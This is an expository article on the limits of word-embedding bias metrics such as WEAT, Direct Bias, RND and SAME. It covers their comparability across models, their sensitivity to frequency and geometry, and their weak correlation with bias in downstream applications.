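One argument for the rankings is that they do not depend on single pairs of words. WEFE pools 25 queries and most lists contain many words, so errors in individual words should largely cancel. The evidence supports this for scores within one file. Bommasani and Liang's shortened lists gave nearly the same results as the full ones, most of Du and colleagues' scores held up after retraining, and Rozado's associations rarely reversed even when three quarters of the words defining an axis were missing.

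Pooling helps less when the errors are related. If each of n queries has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

Averaging 25 queries with independent errors reduces the error to 0.2σ, where σ is the error of a single query. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, averaging reduces the error only to 0.57σ, and adding more queries cannot reduce it below about 0.55σ. WEFE's queries reuse many of the same word lists, so their errors are probably somewhat correlated.

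WEFE also averages absolute values, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel. If a file has no bias on a query but its score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, that query counts as about 0.16 on average in the file's mean. Files with noisier vectors for surnames or other rare words will therefore look more biased, however many queries the auditor adds.

The random deletion tests by Rozado and by Bommasani and Liang also leave the source of the words unchanged. A list of first names and a list of pronouns can each give steady results under deletion and still disagree with each other. That may be why Dwyer and colleagues found no significant link between gender and work in a file where first names had shown one. The reversed order of GloVe and word2vec in the two RNSB audits may have a similar cause. A more demanding test would rank the files with each of several published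 lists for the same group and accept only the differences that appear with every list.

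## Why scores from different models are hard to compare

Even if one embedding scores higher than another on every word list, it may not be more biased, because the same score can reflect different amounts of bias in two embeddings. Rotating all the vectors together changes their coordinates but not the cosines between them, so the bias scores stay the same. Stretching the space in some directions changes the cosines and therefore the scores. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) describes this problem in language models, where further training can change association scores by changing the geometry, even if the bias stays the same.

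### What the effect size leaves out

WEAT's effect size divides by the spread of the associations, so in the worked example with four jobs it would stay at 1.67 even if every association shrank tenfold. Adding the same amount to every association doesn't change it either. If each job moved 0.2 towards the male words, all four would lean male, including "nurse", but the effect size would still be 1.67.

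The spread also explains why the effect size cannot exceed 2. Suppose the two target lists are equally long, their average associations lie δ above and δ below the overall average, and v is the average variance within the lists. The variance of all the words together is then δ² + v, so with the population standard deviation

$$d=\frac{2\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2+v}}\le 2$$

The score reaches 2 only when v = 0, that is, when the words within each list all have exactly the same association. Near 2, large differences in how well the lists separate change the score only slightly, as the table shows.

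| Gap between the lists, in standard deviations within a list | Effect size |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.94 |

Many published scores are in this compressed range. GloVe 840B averages 1.39 over the ten original WEAT tests. On careers and families, GloVe scored 1.81 and word2vec 1.89, which look nearly equal. These scores correspond to gaps of 4.3 and 5.8 within-list standard deviations if they were computed with the population standard deviation, and 5.3 and 9.0 if they were computed with the sample standard deviation. Comparing two high scores therefore depends heavily on which standard deviation was used, and most papers do not mention this.

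Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that when each list has only one word, the effect size is always at its maximum or minimum, 2 or −2, however small the difference in cosines. "Door" is more male than "curtain" if "masculine" and "feminine" represent the genders, but more female if "man" and "woman" do, and the effect size is 2 both times. "Dog" and "cat" also get an effect size of 2 from a test statistic of 0.001. Ethayarajh and colleagues call such results highly significant because the formula gives p = 0. But two target words can be split in only two ways, so p = 0.5 if the real grouping is counted. Their examples are therefore stronger evidence of a problem with the effect size than with the p-value. Longer lists make both harder to manipulate.

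A stronger stereotype can lower the effect size. If the association of "engineer" in the worked example rose from 0.10 to 0.30, the difference between the lists would grow from 0.14 to 0.24, but the effect size would fall from 1.67 to 1.41 because the spread would grow faster. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, found this in DistilBERT, a small language model, where a shorter selection of job titles separated male-typed from female-typed jobs more clearly but gave a lower effect size.

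An earlier paper from the same group, *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2021), gives a more extreme example. It reports an effect size of 1.73 for "footballer" and "bishop" against "hairdresser" and "sociologist", and says that replacing "bishop" and "sociologist" with the more strongly stereotyped "lawmaker" and "nurse" reduced it to almost 0. The second figure cannot be right if both male-typed jobs lean more male than both female-typed ones, because the effect size for two words per list is then at least 1.

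### What a comparable score would need

Schröder and colleagues propose two properties that a bias score needs before anyone can compare its size across models. Magnitude-comparability means that the score can reach the same maximum and minimum in every embedding, regardless of the group words' vectors. Trustworthiness means that the score gives its "no bias" value only when every word that should be neutral is equally similar to all the groups.

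WEAT's association for a single word is trustworthy but not comparable. If â is the average of the vectors in A after rescaling each to length 1, and b̂ is the same average for B, then

$$s(w,A,B)=\cos(w,\hat a-\hat b)\,\lVert\hat a-\hat b\rVert$$

The second factor depends only on the group words. If the male and female averages are 0.5 apart in one embedding and 0.25 apart in another, a job at the same angle to the gender direction gets twice the score in the first. Schröder and colleagues measured this distance in ten language models in 2024 and found values from 0.198 to 5.206. Two averages of unit-length vectors cannot be more than 2 apart, so the program probably did not rescale the vectors to unit length. The range therefore does not show how much the limit on WEAT's association varies.

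The effect size is comparable by Schröder and colleagues' definition, since it runs from −2 to 2 in every embedding, but it is not trustworthy. It is 0 whenever the two word lists have the same average lean, even if every word in them leans male, and it is undefined if every word leans equally, because the spread is then 0. Comparability in this sense is also a weak requirement, since a shared range does not make a score of 1.2 in one embedding equivalent to 1.2 in another. Schröder and colleagues advise against using the effect size to compare amounts of bias. They accept a high score with a low p-value as evidence of a stereotype, but say that a low score is not evidence of its absence.

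Their alternative, SAME (Scoring Association Means of Word Embeddings), removes the factor that varies between embeddings and averages the absolute values:

$$\mathrm{SAME}(W)=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}\left|\cos(w,\hat a-\hat b)\right|$$

SAME is nearly the same as Direct Bias with c = 1, but the two can measure words along different directions. Direct Bias uses the direction in which the differences between paired words vary most, which may not be the direction the pairs have in common. For example, if two pairs have the differences (1, 2) and (1, −2), they share only the first coordinate, but the second varies more. Direct Bias would measure words along the second coordinate and SAME along the first.

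The test of SAME used 330 versions of BERT with known biases. Each was trained further on sentences such as "the nurse enjoyed her lunch", with a chosen share of male pronouns for each of 258 occupations. SAME and WEAT's single-word association each accounted for about 40% of the variation in those shares, and Direct Bias for about 10%. SAME and WEAT necessarily tie, because within one model they differ only by a constant factor. Across groups of five models trained with the same pronoun shares, the spread of the word scores varied by 12% for SAME, 15% for WEAT and 31% for Direct Bias.

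The improvement over WEAT is modest, and all 330 models are versions of one language model with the same number of dimensions. The experiment therefore does not test comparisons between the downloadable files, which differ in algorithm, training text and number of dimensions. Differences in the number of dimensions affect both SAME and Direct Bias, because random directions overlap more in 25 dimensions than in 300. Each score has the same maximum in every file, but the score expected by chance is higher in files with fewer dimensions.

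### Why Direct Bias and WEAT can disagree

The formula for a single word's association also explains how a file can do well on Direct Bias and badly on WEAT. Let g be the gender direction that Direct Bias uses. The difference between the male and female averages is a multiple of g plus a remainder r at right angles to it, so for a word vector w of length 1

$$s(w,A,B)=\alpha\,(w\cdot g)+w\cdot r$$

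where α is the length of the part along g. Direct Bias depends only on w · g. Suppose α is 0.4 and "nurse" has a cosine of −0.1 with g. The part along g contributes −0.04 to the association. If the remainder contributes −0.05, the total is −0.09, and more than half of it would survive the removal of g.

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, computed the differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" in GloVe, word2vec and fastText embeddings and found the directions that explain most of the variation among them. The leading direction explained about 48%, the top five nearly 80% and the top ten more than 93%. They then removed the directions from the vectors, one at a time or cumulatively, and measured the bias again.

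Removing the leading direction cut Direct Bias to nearly zero in all three embeddings, and removing more directions had almost no further effect. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more directions were removed, and no single direction changed them much. Each removal also moved words further from their original positions and changed their nearest neighbours.

The result for Direct Bias is close to true by definition, because Direct Bias measures words along the leading direction. The high percentages are also weaker evidence of a simple gender direction than they look, because a few word pairs can vary in only as many directions as there are pairs. The WEAT result is more informative. It means that the difference between a Direct Bias of 0.02 in one file and 0.08 in another may depend mostly on what share of each file's gender information lies along one line, and little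 on how much there is in total.

### Vector length and the choice of distance

Relative Norm Distance (RND) uses straight-line distance, so unlike cosine similarity it depends on the lengths of the vectors. Doubling every vector in a file doubles its RND without changing the cosine similarity between any two words. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, found an average vector length of 8.30 in GloVe 840B and 2.04 in the word2vec Google News file. If the two files differed only in this scale, GloVe's RND would be about four times as large.

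WEFE found a fivefold drop in RND on ethnicity after gender debiasing of the Google News file. Part of that drop may come from vector length, because hard debiasing rescales vectors to length 1. Rescaling would roughly halve RND for words of average length, so it probably does not explain the whole drop.

Rescaling every vector to length 1 before the test removes this problem but leaves another. For a trait word x of length 1 and a group average m,

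$$\lVert m-x\rVert^2=\lVert m\rVert^2+1-2\,m\cdot x$$

where m · x is the average cosine between x and the group's words. A group whose words point in many directions has a short average vector. Suppose a trait word has an average cosine of 0.3 with both groups, so that its WEAT association is 0, and the group averages have lengths of 0.8 and 0.6. The distances are then 1.02 and 0.87, and the word adds 0.15 to RND. The score therefore partly measures how tightly each group's words cluster, which may depend on how common its names are.

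Effect sizes also vary with the distance measure. Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021), in *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings*, repeated the ten WEAT tests with cosine similarity, Euclidean (straight-line) distance, Manhattan distance (the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate) and Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the trait words. They ignored the direction of the effect. The table shows the average effect size and the number of significant tests for three of the measures.

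| Measure | GloVe 840B: effect size | word2vec: effect size | GloVe 840B: significant tests | word2vec: significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 1.39 | 1.13 | 9 | 7 |
| Euclidean | 1.41 | 1.13 | 9 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.79 | 0.84 | 3 | 5 |

Cosine and Euclidean distance give almost the same results, probably because dividing by the spread removes most of the effect of vector length. GloVe looks more biased than word2vec on both, but slightly less biased on Mahalanobis distance. In one race test, GloVe scores 1.41 and word2vec 0.58 with cosines, but both score 0.82 with Manhattan distance. In another, GloVe scores higher with cosines (1.50 to 1.31), but word2vec scores higher with Manhattan distance (1.44 to 0.93).

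The Mahalanobis results are the least reliable because this distance requires an estimate of how all 300 coordinates vary together, and the trait lists have at most 25 words. Azarpanah and Farhadloo added synonyms and used a method designed for small samples, but the estimates must still be rough. Manhattan distance needs no such estimate, but it depends on the directions of an embedding's axes, which are largely arbitrary, so it is not a better standard than cosine similarity.

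### The cosine between unrelated words

A cosine of 0.2 is about average in one embedding file and high in another. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) sampled 2,000 word vectors from each of several embeddings and found an average cosine of 0.192 in the 100-dimensional GloVe 6B file and 0.059 in word2vec Google News. This happens because vectors spread unevenly through the space. Mu and Viswanath found that all the words in a file share a common component. In GloVe 840B its length is 3.15, over a third of the average vector's length. Even after they subtracted it, a few directions contained much of what remained.

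The shared component partly cancels in WEAT, which subtracts one average cosine from another. It still affects the lengths by which cosines divide, and a few dominant directions can swamp the rest. To correct for this, Ono and colleagues "whitened" the vectors. They subtracted the average vector μ and rescaled the space so that it varies equally in every direction:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

where Σ is the matrix that records how the coordinates vary together. They then reran the ten WEAT tests on GloVe, word2vec and five language models, and 22 of the 70 results changed from significant to non-significant or the other way round.

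After whitening, the effect size on the largest race test fell from 0.95 to 0.24 in GloVe, and the result was no longer significant in either GloVe or word2vec. The effect size for the link between gender and careers hardly changed, falling from 1.72 to 1.63 in GloVe and from 1.89 to 1.81 in word2vec. Associations of mathematics and science with men lost significance in word2vec but not in GloVe. An audit that whitened its vectors would therefore reach different conclusions about race, and about which model has more gender bias, than one that did not.

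It is less clear whether the original or the whitened scores are closer to the truth. Whitening improved GloVe's agreement with human ratings of word similarity on all three benchmarks, from 0.48 to 0.59 on one of them, which is some reason to trust the whitened scores. Word2vec's agreement fell slightly on two benchmarks and rose on the third. Word2vec's space was more even than GloVe's before whitening, but three of its ten results changed, compared with one of GloVe's, so unevenness alone does not predict how much a score will change.

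### Word frequency

Mu and Viswanath also found that the dominant directions largely reflect how common a word is. Differences in frequency between the words for two groups can therefore affect a bias score, and these differences vary from one training text to another.

One reason, according to Ethayarajh and colleagues, is that word frequency can affect WEAT scores. In skip-gram word2vec, the squared length of a word's vector depends on the logarithm of the word's frequency. Suppose "door" occurs equally readily near "he" and "she", so its dot product with each is the same, say 2. If the vector for "door" has length 2, "he" length 5 and "she" length 4, the cosines are 0.20 and 0.25. WEAT would then score "door" as leaning female, although it is equally associated with both words in the text. The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the co-occurrence data exactly, which real ones do not.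 Ethayarajh and colleagues expected the problem to be small for gender, where words such as "man" and "woman" are about equally common, and larger for lists such as pleasant and unpleasant words.

In Wikipedia, "man" occurs nearly twice as often as "woman", and "he" more than three times as often as "she". Valentini and colleagues trained embeddings on a shuffled Wikipedia, where any gender lean is an artefact. Words that occurred more than about 10,000 times leaned strongly male, while rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in skip-gram.

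*Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, by members of the same group, explains how this can happen. Frequent words in shuffled text have nearly the same broad mix of neighbours, so training gives them similar vectors. "He" is more frequent than "she" and ends up closer to other frequent words. The researchers trained skip-gram, GloVe and fastText on shuffled text with 78 combinations of settings, and the similarity between word vectors depended on frequency in every one. Replacing cosines with Euclidean distance did not help.

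They then made three versions of ordinary text by deleting random sentences containing "he", which cut the word's count from nearly 12 million to about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000. "She" still occurred more than 3 million times in each. Because the deletions were random, the remaining sentences used "he" in the same ways as before. The researchers trained new vectors on each version and measured how 4,384 words leaned toward "she" or "he".

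| Algorithm | What happened as "he" became rarer |
|---|---|
| Skip-gram | Frequent words leaned more female; other words hardly changed |
| fastText | All words leaned more female, until even male-typed words did |
| GloVe | Frequent words moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he" |

GloVe changed most. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" leaned more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could lean more male than "wrestler". The researchers found similar patterns for "african" and "european" and for "rich" and "poor". When they removed sentences with "she" instead, GloVe and skip-gram behaved as expected, but fastText did not, which they could not explain.

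These shifts do not affect all scores equally. In fastText, every word moved in the same direction, and a uniform shift cancels in WEAT's effect size but would raise Direct Bias. In GloVe, the shift depends on how often the target word appears, so it cancels only if the words in the two target lists are about equally common, which White and Black first names, for example, probably are not. Two sets of GloVe embeddings trained on texts with the same stereotypes could therefore get different scores just because one text mentions men, or a particular group's names, more often.

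The researchers suggest choosing group words of similar frequency, or duplicating documents before training until the frequencies match. Someone scoring released embeddings can only choose different words, and words with similar frequencies in one model's training text may have different frequencies in another's.

### Measuring association without vectors

Valentini and colleagues prefer a score that bypasses the embedding altogether. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would if they were unrelated. The bias of a word x is its PMI with the female words A minus its PMI with the male words B. The overall frequency of x cancels, which leaves

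$$\mathrm{Bias}(x)=\ln\frac{P(x,A)}{P(x)P(A)}-\ln\frac{P(x,B)}{P(x)P(B)}=\ln\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

If "nurse" makes up 30 of every 100,000 words near the female words and 10 of every 100,000 near the male words, its bias is ln 3, or 1.10. This means "nurse" is three times as likely to occur near the female words as near the male words. Unlike an effect size, the number means the same thing in any text. An earlier paper by the group, *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (2021), showed that the score can also have a confidence interval and a significance test. The score matched gender data on occupations and first names about as well as GloVe and skip-gram did.

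On the shuffled Wikipedia, the PMI score had no clear relation to word frequency, although it leaned slightly male throughout. The score is noisy for rare words. It also counts only direct co-occurrence, so it misses associations that occur through synonyms. Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out that writers mention a nurse's gender mainly when the nurse is a man, and this problem affects the PMI score too.

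For anyone choosing a pre-trained model, the larger obstacle is that PMI needs the training text or its co-occurrence counts, which the released files do not include. Even with the text, PMI would measure bias in the text, which can differ from bias in the vectors. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained skip-gram on Wikipedia and used their own score, RIPA, to compare words' gender associations in the vectors with those implied by the co-occurrence counts. For 200 randomly chosen words, the average strength of the association was almost the same in the text (0.125) and the vectors (0.119). For 68 words from gender-stereotyped analogies, such as "nurse" and "architect", it was 0.253 in the text and 0.450 in the vectors. The comparison relies on estimated constants, but the difference between the two groups of words suggests that skip-gram strengthened the stereotypes in the text, and a PMI score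 would not measure this added bias.

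## Whether the scores predict bias in applications

A bias score would describe only the vectors even if it were perfectly comparable across files. A developer who chooses the file with the lowest score hopes that a program built on it, such as a filter for abusive posts, will treat groups more equally. Researchers call a measure of the vectors "intrinsic" and a measure of a finished system's errors "extrinsic". WEAT, RND and Direct Bias are intrinsic, and so is RNSB, because its sentiment classifier exists only to produce the score.

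Extrinsic measures usually compare precision and recall between groups. Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds, and precision is the share of the cases it flags that are real. Suppose a set of tweets contains 100 hateful ones about men and 100 about women, mixed with harmless ones. A filter flags 100 tweets about men, 80 of them hateful, and 75 about women, 60 of them hateful. Precision is 0.8 for both groups, but recall is 0.8 for men and 0.6 for women, so the filter misses more of the abuse aimed at women.

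### Hundreds of systems with more and less biased vectors

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT predicts such gaps. They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or its version for sentences, but knew of no research confirming that a lower score makes an application fairer. They also had reason to doubt it, because tests of word similarity and analogy, the kind behind the WEFE quality ranking, poorly predict performance in applications.

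One of their applications was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test set, WinoBias, contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and versions with the pronoun's gender switched. The pronoun refers to the physician in both versions. A system that relies on stereotypes does better when the pronoun is "he", so they measured bias as performance on the stereotypical sentences minus performance on the others. The other application was hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets, where they compared performance on tweets about men and tweets about women and, in Spanish, on tweets about migrants and the rest.

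For each application, they trained skip-gram word2vec and fastText vectors on similar text: 440 million words of Wikipedia for coreference, 38 million words of English tweets, and 143 million of Spanish tweets. They then froze the vectors and trained the application on top of them.

To test for a correlation, the researchers needed many embeddings with different amounts of bias, which they produced in two ways. Before training, they deleted up to 5% of the text, removing sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" to weaken a stereotype or "He was a talented housekeeper" to strengthen it. After training, they used an algorithm called Attract-Repel, which moves chosen pairs of words closer together or further apart. They avoided hard debiasing because it leaves words with much the same neighbours, so they expected it to lower WEAT scores without changing the application's behaviour.

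| Application | Relation between WEAT and the gap between groups |
|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate and positive with word2vec, none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive among embeddings altered after training and negative among those altered before |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | Never positive; negative for precision with fastText |
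| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Positive only for recall, with fastText vectors altered before training; negative for precision with word2vec |

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable relation between WEAT scores and bias in applications, and concluded that researchers should test applications directly instead of relying on WEAT. The Spanish results are the weakest evidence because there were fewer embeddings to compare. The migrant test also relied on first names from a study of which names people consider upper or lower class, and such names are rare in tweets, where people use account handles.

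The study's comparison of unaltered English embeddings is the closest it comes to testing a choice between two downloadable files. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech about men than for hate speech about women. With word2vec, trained on the same tweets, precision was 4 points lower for hate speech about men. Recall was 6 points lower for hate speech about men with both. Changing the algorithm therefore reversed the precision gap and left the recall gap unchanged, a result that no single bias score could have predicted.

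### Matching the word lists to the application

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two kinds of measure had mostly tested different biases. The WEAT lists concern careers, mathematics and science, while WinoBias tests whether a system associates doctors with men and secretaries with women. An embedding could tie mathematics to men without tying secretaries to women, so there is no reason to expect the two measures to agree.

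They solved this by taking the word lists from each application's own dataset. For coreference, they used the male-typed and female-typed jobs in WinoBias, with "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". The hate speech data contain no such lists, so they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, this time between a word and a label such as "hateful". A word four times as likely in hateful tweets as in tweets overall scores 2, the base-2 logarithm of 4. They chose the final lists by hand from the 40 highest-scoring words for each label. For example, "idiot" and "stupid" represent hateful tweets, and "thanks" and "win" represent harmless ones.

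For race, they compared tweets that a program classified as white or African American by estimating the writer's ethnicity from dialect. These lists are less clean than the job lists. The African American list has dialect words such as "tryna" and "goin", but the white list includes "awesome", "amazing" and "nice", so it reflects positive mood as well as dialect.

Katô and Miyao used the same two methods as the earlier study to produce 45 embeddings with different levels of bias. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations between the WEAT effect size and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, a score that combines the two.

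| Application | Lists from the application: word2vec | Lists from the application: fastText | Original WEAT lists: word2vec | Original WEAT lists: fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.06 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

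When the word lists matched, WEAT predicted the coreference gap well. RNSB correlated with the gap at only 0.56 to 0.67, although it trains a classifier and so resembles an application more closely. The earlier claim that WEAT does not correlate with application bias is too broad, because mismatched word lists caused much of the missing correlation in coreference.

The new result is narrower than a correlation of 0.9 suggests. Katô and Miyao altered the embeddings using the same jobs and pronouns that both measures test, which spread the effect sizes across almost the whole range from −2 to 2. Unaltered embeddings differ much less, so the correlation among them would probably be weaker. The two halves of the table also differ in the word lists used to alter the embeddings, because Katô and Miyao used the original WEAT lists for both altering and scoring in one half. The near-zero correlations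 show that strengthening the link between men and mathematics hardly affects how a system handles doctors and secretaries.

They also failed to reproduce the earlier study's one positive result, a moderate correlation in coreference with word2vec and the original lists. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expanded their lists with each word's 100 nearest neighbours, while the later study used ten, so the earlier study's alterations may have affected more job titles.

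For hate speech, matching the lists hardly helped. Only one of the 96 correlations for that application has a p-value below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about five if the tests were independent. There may still be a weak relation. If an embedding ties African American dialect to hateful words, the filter should flag more tweets in that dialect, catching more real abuse but also raising more false alarms. The correlations for WEAT with matched lists have the signs this predicts for precision and recall, for gender and race, and with both algorithms. But they are small, and precision and recall tend to move in opposite directions, so the eight correlations amount to about four pieces of evidence.

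Katô and Miyao suggest that some applications resemble the score more closely than others. Resolving a pronoun means linking "he" or "she" to a job title, which is almost what WEAT measures. A hate speech filter classifies a whole tweet, and a hateful word does not always make a tweet hateful. The filter also seems to depend little on the embedding's bias. In the word2vec systems, the racial gap in precision varied by only about 2.5 percentage points while the WEAT effect size went from one extreme to the other.

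Even for coreference, F1 still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and other sentences when the WEAT score was 0. Some of this gap may come from the coreference system's training text. Schröder and colleagues object to extrinsic tests because they mix the embedding's bias with that of the task. The objection is fair for comparing embeddings without any application in mind, but a developer needs the combined figure because users are exposed to both biases.

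### Released and debiased files

Both correlation studies altered their own embeddings. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) used 16 embeddings, mostly GloVe vectors and published or reproduced debiased versions of them. The application decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A person prepared a meal" implies neither "He prepared a meal" nor "She prepared a meal". With ordinary GloVe vectors, the system gave sentences like these an average probability of following of 0.88 when they contained "he" and 0.31 when they contained "she".

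Five existing scores predicted the size of this error poorly. Direct Bias correlated with it at 0.10, SemBias at 0.09, and the best of the five at 0.43. With 16 embeddings, a correlation must reach about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level. Dawkins then built a score from several gender directions derived from first names, and its correlation was 0.67. That figure is probably too high, because Dawkins chose the number of directions by how well they worked on the same embeddings.

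Debiasing could make the system treat the pronouns alike without making its answers correct. After a method that repeatedly removes whatever a classifier can use to detect gender, the probabilities were 0.87 for both "he" and "she". Neither sentence follows, so the system now made the same mistake about both. Hard debiasing narrowed the difference between the pronouns from 0.57 to 0.24 but barely reduced the overall error. Dawkins also notes that results did not vary significantly among embeddings without debiasing. If that holds for other systems, the choice among unaltered embeddings matters less than the rankings suggest.

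In *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from their biographies. They found that standard debiasing could make the classifiers more gender-biased, even though it lowered the embeddings' bias scores. They argue that debiasing removes noise from the gender information that remains, which makes it easier for the classifiers to use.

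Sogancioglu and Kaya (2022), in *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction*, compared four released models trained on different texts. Two were word embeddings, the Google News file and BioWordVec, a fastText embedding trained on PubMed. The other two were language models, BERT and Clinical-BERT, a version of BERT trained on hospital notes. Sogancioglu and Kaya measured the Direct Bias of words related to depression, then trained classifiers to recognise depression in hospital notes. Each of the 312 test notes appeared twice, once with male and once with female pronouns.

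The table compares the shares of depression cases that the classifiers missed in men and women. A ratio of 1 means the shares were equal, and 0.5 means the share was half as large for the favoured group, whose name follows the ratio. For the last two columns, Sogancioglu and Kaya removed or neutralised the pronouns in the training notes, so any remaining difference should come mainly from the embedding.

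| Model | Direct Bias and lean | Original notes, support vector machine | Neutral notes, support vector machine | Neutral notes, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.02, female | 0.95, women | 0.76, women | 1.00 |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.04, male | 0.81, women | 0.62, men | 0.92, men |
| word2vec Google News | 0.04, female | 0.90, women | 0.36, women | 0.88, women |
| BioWordVec | 0.09, male | 0.90, men | 0.72, men | 0.79, men |

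With neutral training notes, whenever the classifier favoured a group, the model's depression words leaned towards that same group. However, the size of a model's Direct Bias did not predict how uneven the classifier's ratio was. Google News and Clinical-BERT have the same Direct Bias, but their ratios with the support vector machine are 0.36 and 0.62. BioWordVec has the highest Direct Bias, yet its ratio is more even than both of these with the support vector machine and the least even of the four with the random forest. These ratios are based on few errors, since swapping the pronouns changed the prediction for only 10 to 30 of the 312 notes in the original experiment.

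Changing the training data affected the ratio more than the choice of model did. When Sogancioglu and Kaya trained the support vector machine on the original notes and copies with the pronouns swapped, the ratio was 0.97 for all four models, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved.

### Errors about a group and errors for its members

WinoBias measures errors in sentences about women and men, but a system can also work less well for women who use it. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that this kind of inequality can be completely independent of the associations in a model. They do not count the coreference gap as unfairness to users, because it depends on whom a sentence mentions, not on who wrote it. The race test by Katô and Miyao comes closer to their definition of unfairness, since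 it sorts tweets by the writer's dialect.

Their thought experiment has four groups of people, from the north, east, west and south. Northerners use "eastern" as a negative word, easterners use "western", westerners use "southern" and southerners use "northern". Nobody uses the word for their own group. A sentiment program trained on their writing learns that all four words are negative. If a developer debiases "northern" so that it no longer counts as negative, northerners gain nothing, because they never use the word, and the program gets worse at judging the sentiment of southerners' writing.

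The argument holds only if groups don't use their own names in distinctive ways. Cabello and colleagues support this with studies of real language, including one that found that Democrats on Twitter mentioned Trump and the Republican Party more often than Republicans did. They make an exception for reclaimed slurs. The thought experiment proves that one kind of bias can occur without the other, but not how often this happens.

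Their experiment on 13 language models is weaker support. They compared three association scores for gender and occupations with how well each model predicted the words that men and women chose to complete a sentence. The scores did not predict which models were more equally accurate for men and women. RoBERTa-base, for example, was among the most biased on one association score but had nearly equal accuracy for both. But the three scores often differed on which models were biased, and every model's accuracy for men and women differed by less than 1.7 points. With so few models and such small differences, a modest relation could easily go unnoticed.

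### Sentence embeddings in retrieval

Newer systems often use embeddings of whole sentences to find documents, which a language model then reads before answering. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, compared such embeddings by score and by outcome. They asked questions with many right answers, such as who is a famous athlete, and checked whether the top document was about a woman (+1) or a man (−1). The average over all questions is the embedder's bias E. They scored the final answers in the same way to get the system's bias R, and the language model's answers without any document to get L. The three fit a simple relation:

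$$R = s\,E + L + \varepsilon$$

The slope s is the system's sensitivity to the embedder, and ε covers other influences, such as irrelevant documents. Kim and colleagues trained one embedder further to create versions with many levels of bias, and tested 20 of them for gender and 20 for politics with each of six language models. The relation was linear in every case, but the slope was steep for gender and shallower for liberal versus conservative views, where it also differed more between language models.

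A balanced embedder did not produce balanced answers. The language models already favoured men, so the embedder had to lean towards women by 0.32 to 0.38 to balance the answers of the three Llama models. On politics, the embedder needed almost no lean (0.04) with the largest Llama model but a conservative lean of 0.53 with Mistral. An embedder that gives balanced answers with one language model may therefore not do so with another. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends the linear relation to systems that retrieve several documents and finds that it fits less well as the number of documents grows.

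These embedder scores predict outcomes better than WEAT does for hate speech, but E already includes part of the application because it describes the documents an embedder retrieves from a particular collection. A developer could not look it up before building the system, since it is not a property of the vectors alone.

### What a developer can infer from a low score

A low WEAT score means the vectors do not strongly link the particular words in the test's lists. The score is useful evidence about an application only if the application makes nearly the same comparison, as coreference does, and the lists come from the application's own vocabulary. Schröder and colleagues point out that document clustering and text similarity use cosines directly, so scores based on cosines are more relevant there. For a classifier trained on top of the vectors, the depression study suggests a score may indicate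 which group the system will favour, but not by how much.

The remaining evidence has to come from testing the application itself. A developer choosing between two embedding files can train the application several times on each, so that random variation between runs isn't mistaken for a difference between the files. Swapping pronouns or names in the test texts and counting how many decisions change shows whether the system treats a group differently when the texts are otherwise the same. Checking whether errors vary with who wrote the text requires a separate test, using labelled texts by members of each group.

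Small test sets can hide large differences. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between a recall of 0.80 for one group and 0.75 for another, a developer needs about 1,100 actual positive cases per group. The hate speech test set of Katô and Miyao has 1,837 tweets about men and 1,594 about women, but these totals include harmless tweets, which don't count toward recall. Tests with swapped pronouns usually need fewer texts because they compare two versions of the same text.
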